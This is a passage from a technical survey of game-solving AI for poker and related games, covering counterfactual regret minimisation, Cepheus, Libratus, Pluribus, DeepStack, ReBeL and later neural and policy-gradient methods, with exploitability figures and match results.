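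Johanson, who worked on Polaris, later re-analysed the recorded hands. His method uses the program's known strategy to score the other cards that Polaris could have held during the same betting, which gives much more information per hand. By this estimate, Polaris was ahead in all four matches of 2007, by 32 to 65 mbb/g, and was the better player even though it lost the event. Three of the four leads are significant at the 95% level. The analysis also supports Polaris's win in 2008.

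Polaris used aggressive strategies as well as near-equilibrium ones. Its one win in 2007 came from a deliberately aggressive strategy. Laak and Eslami found this strategy harder to face than the near-equilibrium one, even though it used a card abstraction only a quarter of the size. The 2008 version switched between five strategies during a match, depending on which suited the opponent's recent play. One was close to an equilibrium of the smaller game, and the other four were aggressive in different ways.

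### Match results and exploitability

In 2011 Johanson and his colleagues found a way to calculate how exploitable a strategy is in the full game of limit hold'em. They found that strategies were far more exploitable there than in the smaller games used for earlier measurements.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compares the exploitability of several Alberta programs with how much each lost to Cepheus, the group's near-perfect program of 2014. Alberta's entries in the annual computer competition are called Hyperborean. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g).

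| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean, 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean, 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus, 2014 | 0.986 | – |

The version of Polaris that beat professionals could have lost 235 mbb/g to an ideal opponent, almost a third of what a player loses by folding every hand. No human found that weakness, and Cepheus does not search for it, because an equilibrium strategy is not designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

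The 2009 program shows most clearly why programs should not be judged by match results alone. It lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 programs did, but it was far more exploitable. Its developers had solved a very detailed abstraction in separate fragments, a method without theoretical guarantees.

### Cepheus: limit hold'em essentially solved

Cepheus uses the full game of heads-up limit hold'em instead of a simplified version. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced it in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* as the first solution of a nontrivial game of hidden information that people play competitively.

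Treating hands that differ only in their suits as identical reduces the game's 3.2 × 10^14 information sets to 1.38 × 10^13, still about 360 times as many as in the largest poker game previously solved. Storing CFR's two numbers for each action, at four bytes each, would take 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and arranged them so that they compressed to about a thirteenth of their size. Without the average strategy, which the team later discarded, the data took less than 11 terabytes.

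The team divided the game into 110,565 pieces and shared these among 199 computers, while another computer handled the opening part of the game. Each machine loaded a piece from its disk, updated it with CFR+ and saved it. One pass through the game took about an hour. The team ran 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, using as much computation as one processor core running for 900 years.

Cepheus's final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. The program plays the strategy from the last iteration because the average of all iterations was more exploitable. CFR's convergence theorem covers only the average, but the exploitability figure does not depend on the theorem, because the team directly calculated the strategy's loss to the best possible opponent.

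Bowling and his colleagues call the game "essentially solved" if a human lifetime of play is too short to tell the strategy from an exact solution with 95% confidence. They imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, which comes to about 61 million hands. Chance makes the average result per hand over that lifetime vary with a standard deviation of

```
5 big blinds / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds = 0.64 mbb/g
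```

A normally distributed result falls at least 1.64 standard deviations below its average one time in twenty. Here, 1.64 standard deviations is about 1.05 mbb/g, so the researchers set the threshold at 1 mbb/g. Someone who played the best possible counter-strategy for all 70 years would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind Cepheus.

This is the strongest kind of evidence any of these programs has. Cepheus's expected loss is at most 0.986 mbb/g against any opponent, including ones nobody has built yet, provided the players alternate seats. It can still lose individual sessions, and it may not win as much as possible from weak players. The calculation also proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under perfect play.

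Games against people only supplement that proof. Over two years, visitors to the project's website played about 3.6 million hands and lost 170 mbb/g on average. To avoid mistaking luck for skill, Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g in the second half.

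### Claudico's loss and the need to recompute

No-limit hold'em is far too large for anyone to repeat the Cepheus computation. Carnegie Mellon's Claudico, which relied heavily on abstraction, played four professionals in Pittsburgh in the spring of 2015. It lost 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 92 mbb/g. The organisers called this a statistical tie because the margin fell short of 95% significance, but 92 mbb/g is a large loss by professional standards.

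A program can reduce its dependence on abstraction by recomputing its strategy during play. The solution of the smaller game serves as a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game. When a hand reaches a particular sequence of bets and shared cards, the program solves a more detailed version of the rest of the hand, which is called subgame solving. Go programs have always worked in a similar way, but in games with hidden information, simply solving the rest of the hand on its own can make a strategy easier to beat.

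### Why naive re-solving can backfire

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to illustrate the problem. A coin lands heads or tails, and only Ann sees it. She can either sell the coin or play. Selling earns her $0.50 if the coin is heads and costs her $0.50 if it is tails. If she plays, Bob guesses which side is up, and she loses $1 if he is right and wins $1 if he is wrong.

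Bob's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Playing with heads then earns Ann 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.50, the same as selling. Playing with tails costs her $0.50, also the same as selling, so she averages zero whether she plays or sells.

If Ann instead earns $0.50 for selling tails and loses $0.50 for selling heads, Bob should guess heads 75% of the time, although the guessing part of the game has not changed. His best strategy there depends on what Ann could have earned by selling, so he cannot find it by examining that part alone.

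The naive method fills this gap by assuming that Ann has followed the blueprint so far. Suppose that in the original game the blueprint has Ann play three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When she plays, the coin is heads 60% of the time, so Bob's best reply to the blueprint is always to guess heads. But Ann can depart from the blueprint by selling every time the coin lands heads, for $0.50, and playing every time it lands tails, for $1. She then averages $0.75.

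Bob's blueprint strategy was poor, but better than the recomputed one. Under the blueprint, he guessed heads half the time, guessed tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise gave up, paying Ann $1. Ann could average at most $0.50 against it. Recomputing more carefully raised Bob's exploitability from $0.50 to $0.75 because the calculation treated Ann's earlier choices as fixed, when she was free to change them.

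Safe subgame solving adds a choice for Ann in its calculation, before the guessing begins. She can either enter the subgame or take what she could have earned there against Bob's blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. If Bob's new strategy gave her more than that with either side of the coin, she would enter with that side. Bob can always hold her to these amounts by playing his blueprint, so the solution never leaves her better off, and the new strategy is at most as exploitable as the blueprint.

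This condition alone allows many strategies, including the blueprint itself, so researchers added further rules. Maxmargin solving compares Ann's payoff with the blueprint's in each case and makes the smallest reduction as large as possible. Reach solving, which Brown and Sandholm introduced, also counts what Ann gave up to reach the subgame. She sacrifices $0.50 when she plays with heads instead of selling, so Bob can let her earn up to $0.50 with heads without making playing better than selling. He can then defend better against tails.

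| Bob's strategy | Guesses heads | Ann's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50%, and gives up 25% | $0.50 |
| Naive re-solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with reach | 50% | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | $0 |

In poker, reach solving lets a program guard less against hands that the opponent should already have folded, such as an unsuited seven and two, the worst starting hand.

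Strict safety makes a program cautious, so Brown and Sandholm relaxed it. They replaced the payoffs against the blueprint with estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best one that subgame solving could have found. These estimates can be accurate even when the blueprint is weak. In a two-round version of hold'em, an abstraction 0.02% the size of the full game produced a strategy for the first player that could lose 112 mbb/g. Perfect play would lose 37 mbb/g, and the abstraction's estimate was 35.

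The researchers tested these methods on poker games small enough for them to measure exploitability. In one game, naive re-solving raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/g, while the safe method with estimates lowered it to about 10. In a three-round game, the naive method reduced it from 346 to 79 and the safe method reduced it to 73. In a third game, the naive method cut it by 94% and the safe method by 75%. Naive re-solving is therefore often effective, but its results are unreliable.

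### Libratus: two-player no-limit hold'em

Brown and Sandholm's Libratus combined a blueprint strategy, a subgame solver and a program that extended the blueprint overnight. The blueprint distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds. It grouped 55 million combinations of private and shared cards into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion combinations into 1.25 million buckets in the fourth. Libratus computed the blueprint by playing against itself with Monte Carlo CFR, a sampling version of CFR. Later in self-play, it usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times faster.

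Libratus used the coarse half of its blueprint only to estimate what each opposing hand was worth, and these estimates supplied the payoffs for subgame solving. From the third round onwards, it solved the rest of the hand with CFR+ and treated every hand separately. If the opponent made a bet that was not in its model, Libratus added that bet and solved the subgame again, which is called nested subgame solving. In a small test game, exploitability was 119 mbb/g with this method, compared with 1,465 mbb/g with translation.

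When Libratus first reached the third round of a hand, it used naive re-solving, which often works well and needs less precomputed data. It then switched to the safe method for the rest of the hand. It also randomly changed all its bet sizes by up to 8% from hand to hand, so that its opponents would have to keep adapting.

Brown and colleagues explain that solving to the end of the game took too much computation in the first two rounds, so Libratus normally played its blueprint there and rounded unusual bets to the nearest size in it. The third part of the system filled the gaps this left. Each night it chose up to three sizes that opponents had often bet in the first round and that were far from any in the blueprint, and computed strategies for them. The players' search for weaknesses therefore guided its computation, but it did not try to model or exploit their habits.

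Brown and Sandholm's Libratus used Monte Carlo CFR for the blueprint and CFR+ for subgame solving. It did not use neural networks, although some surveys say it did. The only neural network in Brown and Sandholm's account is in DeepStack, a rival poker program.

The team first tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their own program that had won the 2016 computer competition. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

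| Version of Libratus | Result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint without its least likely actions | +18 ± 21 |
| Subgame solving, with only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Full subgame solving | +63 ± 28 |

The blueprint alone was no better than the previous champion, and most of the improvement came from recomputing during play.

In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, four professionals who specialised in two-player no-limit hold'em. They shared a prize pool of $200,000, most of it divided according to their results. Libratus won by 147 mbb/g overall and finished ahead of each of them individually. The Gradient's *Libratus* reports this margin as 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, which is almost three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player.

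The figure of 147 mbb/g comes from the chips actually won, without the statistical correction for luck that Brown and Sandholm later used for Pluribus. If the hands are independent, the p-value is 0.0002, so two equal sides would produce a result this good about twice in 10,000 matches. The hands were not quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but the margin is large enough that this hardly matters.

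The match is strong evidence that Libratus was better than these four people under these conditions. It does not show the most that another opponent could win against Libratus, and the full game is too large for the calculation that gave Cepheus its bound. The theorem about subgame solving limits the extra loss in terms of the error in Libratus's estimates, but nobody knows how large that error was.

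### Pluribus: six players

Most people play hold'em with more than two players, where an equilibrium offers much less protection. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from the others. Every equilibrium spaces them evenly, but there are infinitely many even spacings. If each player picks a different one, they end up unevenly spaced, although each has followed an equilibrium. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

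CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with six players, so there is no such guarantee for Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built in 2019 to play six-player no-limit hold'em. They aimed to beat strong professionals consistently in practice rather than to find a particular kind of mathematical solution.

One server with 64 processor cores computed the blueprint in 8 days, using 12,400 core-hours, which cost about $144 at the cloud rates of the time. The program started from random play and used Monte Carlo CFR, with extra weight on later iterations during the early part of the run. Brown and Sandholm (2019) state in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that Pluribus used no graphics processors at any point. It learned without records of human play, but the researchers chose the smaller game's bet sizes by hand after seeing which ones earlier versions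 tended to use.

Pluribus's blueprint was crude because it took so little computation. It used only 200 buckets per round after the first, so each bucket in the fourth round held about 12 million combinations of cards on average. Pluribus normally played the blueprint only in the first round and searched for a better strategy after that.

Libratus's search method did not scale to six players because each additional player makes the rest of the game exponentially larger. When several players remained, Pluribus had to stop its search before the end of the hand and estimate the value of each stopping point. Using a fixed value for each point would fail, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, because opponents can change their play.

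Pluribus's solution was to let every player change strategy at the stopping point. Each player still in the hand chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the game:

- the blueprint itself;
- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probability of calling multiplied by five;
- the blueprint with the probabilities of raising multiplied by five.

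When the search stops before the end of a hand, each player chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the hand, or a mix of them. Where a strategy is made by multiplying the probability of an action such as folding, the program rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The players choose without seeing one another's choices, and CFR solves this choice together with the other moves in the search. Pluribus then estimates the outcome by playing the hand to the end with the chosen strategies, much as early Go programs used playouts. The search has to find a balanced strategy for Pluribus, because if it bets only with strong cards, for example, its opponents can switch to the fold-heavy strategy and win less often but lose less. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping early reduced the computing and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

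The search also has to account for the cards that Pluribus could have held. Pluribus keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible private hands of every player, including itself, as an outside observer would judge them from the betting. It computes a strategy for every hand it could hold, then follows the strategy for the hand it has. These probabilities assume that the opponents have played as Pluribus would have, so the method is a form of naive re-solving and can leave Pluribus open to exploitation. Pluribus reduces this risk, but does not remove it, by always solving from the start of the current betting round and letting opponents deviate from the assumed strategy anywhere within that round.

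Pluribus played 10,000 hands in each of two formats. In one, a single copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. The copies could not deliberately cooperate, because none could identify its opponents.

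| Format | Pluribus's win rate (mbb/g) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Five copies, one professional | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |

Both results rely on AIVAT, a correction for luck. It subtracts an estimate of how much the dealt cards and the program's own random choices helped or hurt, and averages over the hands Pluribus could have held. The correction does not favour either side, even if the estimates are poor. It cuts the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands give roughly as much information as 90,000 would without it.

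The evidence for Pluribus is thinner than for Libratus. The p-values come from a one-sided test of whether Pluribus was winning. A conventional 95% interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/g, which barely includes zero. In the second format, the result against Elias is significant on its own, but the result against Ferguson is not. The experiments also do not rank the human players, because AIVAT can remove most of the luck only from the results of a player whose full strategy is known. Six of the 13 professionals in the first format finished with positive estimated win rates, but the standard errors were so large that these figures mean little.

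The two experiments together make it likely that Pluribus was better than the professionals it faced, but they do not show how it would fare against an opponent who could study it for months. The Go program KataGo beat strong humans and still lost to a specially trained attacker, so beating professionals does not guarantee beating such an opponent.

In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Brown called six-player poker "the final milestone" and said he would move on to other problems. He and Sandholm did not release the code of Libratus or Pluribus, because people play poker for money online. They did publish pseudocode for the main parts. Cepheus's website let visitors inspect its strategy.

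## Neural networks in counterfactual regret minimisation and its rivals

The regret calculation in CFR needs no neural network, but many of the programs built around it since 2017 use one. The network usually either estimates the value of a hand beyond the point where the program stops looking ahead or replaces the table of regrets that CFR would otherwise store. Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals without using a network for either purpose. Networks also reduce the poker knowledge that programmers must supply and allow one algorithm to play both poker and Go.

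### DeepStack: a network at the edge of the search

Each time DeepStack has to act, it runs CFR on the next few moves, plays an action from the resulting strategy and then discards that strategy, so it never stores one for the whole game. This method, which Moravčík and colleagues call continual re-solving, is a form of safe subgame solving. DeepStack uses it from the start of every hand, whereas Libratus normally began subgame solving in the third betting round.

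Between decisions, DeepStack stores two lists. One is its range, the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards, given how it has played. Suppose it is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and its strategy bets every strong hand and half the weak ones. After it bets, its range is two thirds strong and one third weak. The other list gives, for each hand the opponent could hold, the most that the opponent should be able to win from that point. These limits prevent a new calculation from letting the opponent win more than the previous one did. DeepStack updates both lists after its own actions and after each new public card, but not when the opponent acts, so it never has to round an unusual bet to a size it has already analysed.

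Solving to the end of the hand takes too long in the early rounds, so DeepStack looks about four actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. One number per position would be enough in chess, but in poker the values also depend on the players' ranges. In the earlier bluffing example, Ann bets 100 chips into a pot of 100. If a third of her bets are bluffs, calling earns Bob nothing on average, but if half are bluffs it earns him 50, even though the pot and public cards are the same. The network therefore takes both players' ranges as input, along with the pot size and public cards, and returns a value for every hand each player could hold. CFR changes the players' strategies in every iteration, which changes their ranges, so the program has to run the network again each time.

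The network has seven layers of 500 units. Moravčík and colleagues trained it without human games, on random poker situations solved with CFR. They first solved 10 million situations with four public cards, then used the network trained on these to help solve a million situations with three. Looking only four actions ahead cuts the calculation from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it further to about 10^7, which a single graphics processor could solve in under five seconds.

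The team proved that if the network's error is below ε and each calculation runs CFR for T iterations, the exploitability of the strategy is less than

```
k₁ × ε + k₂ / √T
```

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. More computation shrinks only the second term. The theorem does not cover the version that played people, because leaving out most bet sizes breaks its assumptions.

To test DeepStack, the International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries. Each agreed to play 3,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em between 7 November and 12 December 2016, with prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars for the best three results. They played 44,852 hands, and DeepStack won by 492 mbb/g. After the AIVAT correction for luck, its estimated advantage was 486 mbb/g, more than 20 standard errors above zero. Only 11 players finished their 3,000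 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin, but its estimated lead of 70 mbb/g over the eleventh was not significant.

DeepStack was almost certainly better than this group, but the result does not show that it was stronger than Libratus, which won by only 147 mbb/g a few weeks later. Libratus faced four specialists who shared $200,000, whereas most of DeepStack's opponents stopped early, and those with no chance of a prize had little reason to concentrate.

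Moravčík and colleagues also tested DeepStack against local best response, a simple opponent that knows a program's exact probabilities and chooses each action as if there would be no more betting. Its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. Local best response won 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot and 4,675 from Hyperborean, both strong abstraction-based programs, while a player who folds every hand loses only 750. It lost more than 350 mbb/g to DeepStack. This is good evidence that re-solving removed the worst weaknesses of abstraction, but a stronger opponent might still find others.

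### Deep CFR: a network instead of the table

DeepStack still used ordinary CFR, with stored regrets, inside each lookahead. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the table of regrets with a neural network. In each iteration, their program samples part of the game by external sampling, as in Monte Carlo CFR. At every information set it reaches, the network estimates the regret for each action, and regret matching turns the estimates into a strategy. The program adds the regrets it has just measured to a large memory, then trains a new network from scratch on that memory.

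CFR uses the total regret for each action, while the network learns the average of the sampled regrets. Both give the same strategy because regret matching uses only the proportions between regrets. If two actions have average regrets of 2 and 1 over 50 samples, their totals are 100 and 50, and either pair gives probabilities of two thirds and one third. A separate network learns the average strategy over all iterations.

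The main test game was flop hold'em, a version of limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. It has more than a billion information sets, and the network had 98,948 weights, or about one for every 10,000 information sets. The network therefore had to treat similar situations alike, as a card abstraction does, but it learned which situations were similar instead of having a programmer decide. Deep CFR outperformed neural fictitious self-play, the leading earlier method of this kind, and was competitive with abstractions designed by poker experts.

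The network's errors limit how close Deep CFR can get to an equilibrium. Brown and colleagues proved that the average regret falls to a level proportional to the square root of the network's excess error, however many iterations the program runs. In tabular CFR, the average regret keeps falling toward zero as the iterations increase.

Later versions of CFR were harder to combine with a network. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, so its totals cannot be recovered from old samples. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, solved this by training each network on the previous network's output. The method replaces negative outputs with zero, discounts the result and adds the newly measured values. It also trains a second network to predict the next values, as predictive CFR+ does.

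The network's learning target also had to change. Counterfactual regrets include the probability that the opponent's actions lead to a situation, which can be tiny late in a long game, so the regrets differ by many orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues removed that probability and used another network to reduce the noise from sampling. Their two versions converged faster than earlier neural forms of CFR in most of eight small games. In flop hold'em they won about 11 chips a hand against five rule-based opponents, while an earlier neural form of CFR lost about 8. That is a clear improvement over the older methods, but opponents that follow fixed rules are weak, and beating them gives little information about exploitability in the larger game.

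### ReBeL: learning from its own searches

AlphaZero trained on positions from its own games, whereas DeepStack trained on random situations. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) compares DeepStack's method to learning Go from randomly placed stones. The paper's program, ReBeL, learns from self-play, but this requires defining a "position" so that it has a fixed value even when cards are hidden.

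"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" (Brown et al., 2020) explains public belief states with a simple card game. Each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose that only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card, which takes 156 numbers, and the referee chooses an action using the probabilities for the card actually dealt. Both players can work out how likely each player is to hold each card, which takes 104 numbers. The best strategy is the same as in the original game, but neither player has any private information. The public events and these probabilities together form a public belief state. In a two-player zero-sum game, this state has a single value under perfect play, as a Go position does.

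ReBeL trains its value network by repeating four steps:

1. It builds a small lookahead tree from the current belief state.
2. It runs CFR on the tree, using the network to estimate values at the edge.
3. It stores the resulting values for the starting state as a training example.
4. It chooses a position at the edge of the tree, using the strategies from a randomly chosen CFR iteration, and starts again from there until the game ends.

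Brown and colleagues tested this on a version of no-limit hold'em without betting in the first two rounds. The network trained by self-play reached about the same exploitability as 125 iterations of tabular CFR on the whole game. A network trained on random belief states learned nothing useful. DeepStack had avoided that failure by using expert knowledge to choose its random situations.

ReBeL does not know a real opponent's probabilities, so it has to assume a strategy, and this can make it exploitable. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rounds with scissors count double, suppose ReBeL chooses second and calculates that the opponent plays rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. Always playing paper is then a best reply, but an opponent who knows ReBeL will do this can always play scissors. ReBeL therefore picks a CFR iteration at random and assumes the strategies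 from that iteration. It may play only rock in one game and only paper in another, but over many games the mixture approaches 40/40/20. Brown and colleagues proved that this approximates an equilibrium without the extra limits that DeepStack needs, provided the network is accurate.

ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 mbb/g. It also beat Dong Kim, who had the best result of the four professionals in the Libratus match, by 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands. The standard error was 69, so the win is about 2.4 standard errors above zero. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 mbb/g with an estimated error of 78, so the margins are too uncertain to rank the two programs. ReBeL used far less poker knowledge than earlier programs, but generating its training games took up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each. Pluribus had computed its blueprint on one server without graphics processors.

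### Student of Games: one algorithm for Go and poker

ReBeL's experiments covered only poker and Liar's Dice. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) applied one algorithm to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard, where detectives hunt a player whose position is usually hidden. Its search, growing-tree CFR, alternates between using CFR to update the regrets throughout the current tree, with a network's values at the edge, and running simulations that add new positions to the tree. The simulations choose moves using an equal mix of AlphaGo's PUCT rule and CFR's average strategy, so the tree grows towards the moves that look important.

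When Student of Games reaches a new position in its search tree, it adds one move in chess and Go, where a single best move is enough, but all of them in games with hidden information, where the right strategy may mix several. It uses safe re-solving, like DeepStack, and learns from self-play, like ReBeL. Schmid and colleagues proved that it approaches an equilibrium as computation increases and the network's errors shrink.

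The table shows its results against specialised programs. The program rated 0 is a weak setting of Stockfish in chess and GnuGo in Go, so ratings are not comparable between the two games.

| Game | Student of Games | AlphaZero | Another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 60,000 simulations | 420 | 592 | Stockfish 8, 16 threads and 4 seconds: 530 |
| Go, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 | 3,139 | Pachi, 100,000 simulations: 869 |

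In chess, Student of Games has an expected score of about 27% against AlphaZero. It is much weaker relative to AlphaZero in Go, where it won 2 of 400 games despite using 16,000 simulations to AlphaZero's 8,000. It was still about 1,100 Elo points stronger than Pachi, and Schmid and colleagues place it at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional.

They suggest that MCTS is more efficient than CFR in games without hidden information. An MCTS simulation updates one path through the tree, while every CFR pass visits the whole tree. Because the tree grows during the search, CFR's total work rises with the square of the number of iterations, so doubling the iterations makes the search take about four times as long. This is a drawback of using one algorithm for games with and without hidden information.

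In poker, Student of Games beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g (95% confidence interval) over 3.1 million hands. This win is reliable but much smaller than the one reported for ReBeL, although the versions of Slumbot may have differed. In Scotland Yard, Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program. It used 400 simulations per move, while PimBot used 10 million simulations of MCTS with determinization.

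A search method due for presentation at the NeurIPS conference in December 2026 keeps public belief states but makes the search safe through regularisation, a penalty that discourages strategies from straying far from a reference. It needs neither DeepStack's limits on the opponent's earnings nor ReBeL's randomly chosen iteration, and it can start a search at any point in the game. In no-limit hold'em it did significantly better against Slumbot than ReBeL and Student of Games did, with a tenth of the training examples and a thirty-second of the search budget.

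### Policy gradients: learning without regrets

Policy-gradient methods use neither CFR nor search. A network plays against itself, and training directly raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. DeepMind improved AlphaGo's second policy network in roughly this way. Researchers long considered the approach unsuitable for games with hidden information because each player's strategy keeps changing to beat the other's. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player favours rock, the opponent learns to play paper, and the first player then learns to play scissors. CFR avoids this problem by averaging its strategies, whereas a policy-gradient program normally plays its latest one.

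Magnetic mirror descent, published in 2023, reduces the circling with two penalties. It chooses the next strategy π to maximise

```
Σ π(a) × q(a)  −  α × KL(π, ρ)  −  (1/η) × KL(π, current strategy)
```

The sum is the expected result, where q(a) is the value of action a. KL measures how far apart two strategies are. The α term pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing every action equally often, and the last term prevents large jumps in strategy. The pull makes the latest strategy settle, but it also shifts the point where it settles slightly towards the reference.

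Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, contains the same three ingredients in a different form. They suspected that PPO had performed badly in earlier studies because researchers had tuned it poorly, especially by giving it too little randomness.

To test this, they needed games large enough to be challenging but small enough to measure exploitability exactly. They used five, with between 6 and 27 million information sets. One, with about 6 million, was a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player sees the other's marks and a player who picks an occupied square must choose again. Ordinary noughts and crosses is a draw under perfect play, but in this version the first player wins an average of 0.67 points a game at equilibrium, counting a win as 1 and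 a loss as −1.

The team compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a related method called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. A fourth was ESCHER, a neural form of CFR. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, with three runs per setting, then ran the best five settings ten more times. The 7,000 runs, of 10 million steps each, took 345,000 hours of processor time. The three policy-gradient methods performed about equally well and had the lowest exploitability overall. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game.

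Rudolph and colleagues do not regard this as proof that policy gradients are better in general. Four of the five games resemble one another, ESCHER was the only form of CFR they tested, and some algorithms might have improved with longer training or settings far from the defaults. They also left out search, so the study does not compare policy gradients with ReBeL or Student of Games.

Xu and colleagues got the opposite result for policy gradients. In their tests, two policy-gradient methods from 2018 did well in Kuhn poker but badly in larger games, and neural CFR usually converged faster. The studies are compatible because Xu and colleagues did not test PPO or magnetic mirror descent and used the same settings in every game, while Rudolph and colleagues did not test the new forms of CFR. Neither study compared the best candidates from both families of methods. The larger study shows that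 a poor result for an untuned policy-gradient method is weak evidence against the whole approach.

Policy-gradient learning has also worked in Stratego, a much larger game in which players see where the opposing pieces stand on the board but not their ranks. According to Schmid and colleagues, a program using the method R-NaD, which adds regularisation to make its latest strategy converge, reached human-level play there in 2022 without any search. In the five games of the 2025 study, R-NaD sometimes matched the general policy-gradient methods but usually did worse, so its success in Stratego does not show that its special design was necessary. Those games were far smaller than Stratego, however, and the ranking could differ at that scale.

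### Where tabular CFR still wins

Tabular CFR remains more accurate when a game is small enough to store. Brown and colleagues ran both ReBeL and tabular CFR on small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, using 1,024 iterations for each calculation.

| Liar's Dice | Exploitability of tabular CFR | Exploitability of ReBeL |
|---|---|---|
| One die each, five faces | 0.001 | 0.015 |
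| One die each, six faces | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| Two dice each, three faces | 0.002 | 0.017 |

ReBeL's figures are upper limits, but the gap is still large, roughly 8 to 15 times. Updating a table's entry for one hand does not overwrite the strategy for another, whereas a network shares its weights among all hands and keeps some error. Rudolph and colleagues used discounted CFR to compute the near-equilibrium opponent even in their comparison of neural methods. Tables lose their advantage when they no longer fit in memory or a pass through the game takes too long.

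Faster hardware is moving that limit, though CFR was slow to benefit from graphics processors. Li and Huang (2026), in *GPU-CFR*, explain that each iteration has millions of tiny steps that depend on one another. A graphics processor finishes each batch in microseconds and then spends most of its time starting the next one, so earlier versions were slower than good code on ordinary processors.

Their solver was published in September 2026. Only the numbers change between iterations, while the tree stays the same, so the solver converts the game into flat lists only once. It groups these lists by depth and processes each depth in one batch. In a part of no-limit hold'em with 433,610 positions, this reduced the operations per iteration from 1,742 to 96. The processor then records the fixed sequence of operations and replays it with a single command.

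On eight games the solver was 30 to 80 times faster than the best previous version for graphics processors. That version was slower than optimised code on ordinary processors, so a better comparison is with LiteEFG, one of the fastest programs of that kind. The new solver was 14 to 258 times faster than LiteEFG on the four largest games, but slower on the smallest. One iteration on the hold'em example took about 0.4 milliseconds, so a thousand take less than half a second. This speed helps programs that re-solve during play, including those with neural networks, because they still run CFR on the part of the game they have reached. However, the largest game tested had 275,983 information sets, and limit hold'em has about 50 million times as many even after suits are merged.

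The update rules are also still improving. VAD-CFR, which a language model evolved in the February 2026 study by Li and colleagues, was the least exploitable version on 15 of 18 games. Like the versions it was compared with, it stores its regrets in a table, so it runs without a neural network.

VAD-CFR's more specialised parts helped mainly on the four training games. One part tracks how strongly the regrets fluctuate and adjusts the discounting to match. Without it, VAD-CFR was typically about seven times more exploitable on the training games, but only about 7% more exploitable on the 14 unseen ones. Another part enlarges positive regrets, and removing it made exploitability nine times higher on the training games and 1.6 times higher on the unseen ones. By contrast, removing the rule that leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average raised exploitability on the unseen games about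 a hundredfold. A simplified version without the specialised parts still beat all the same earlier algorithms on 14 of the 18 games.

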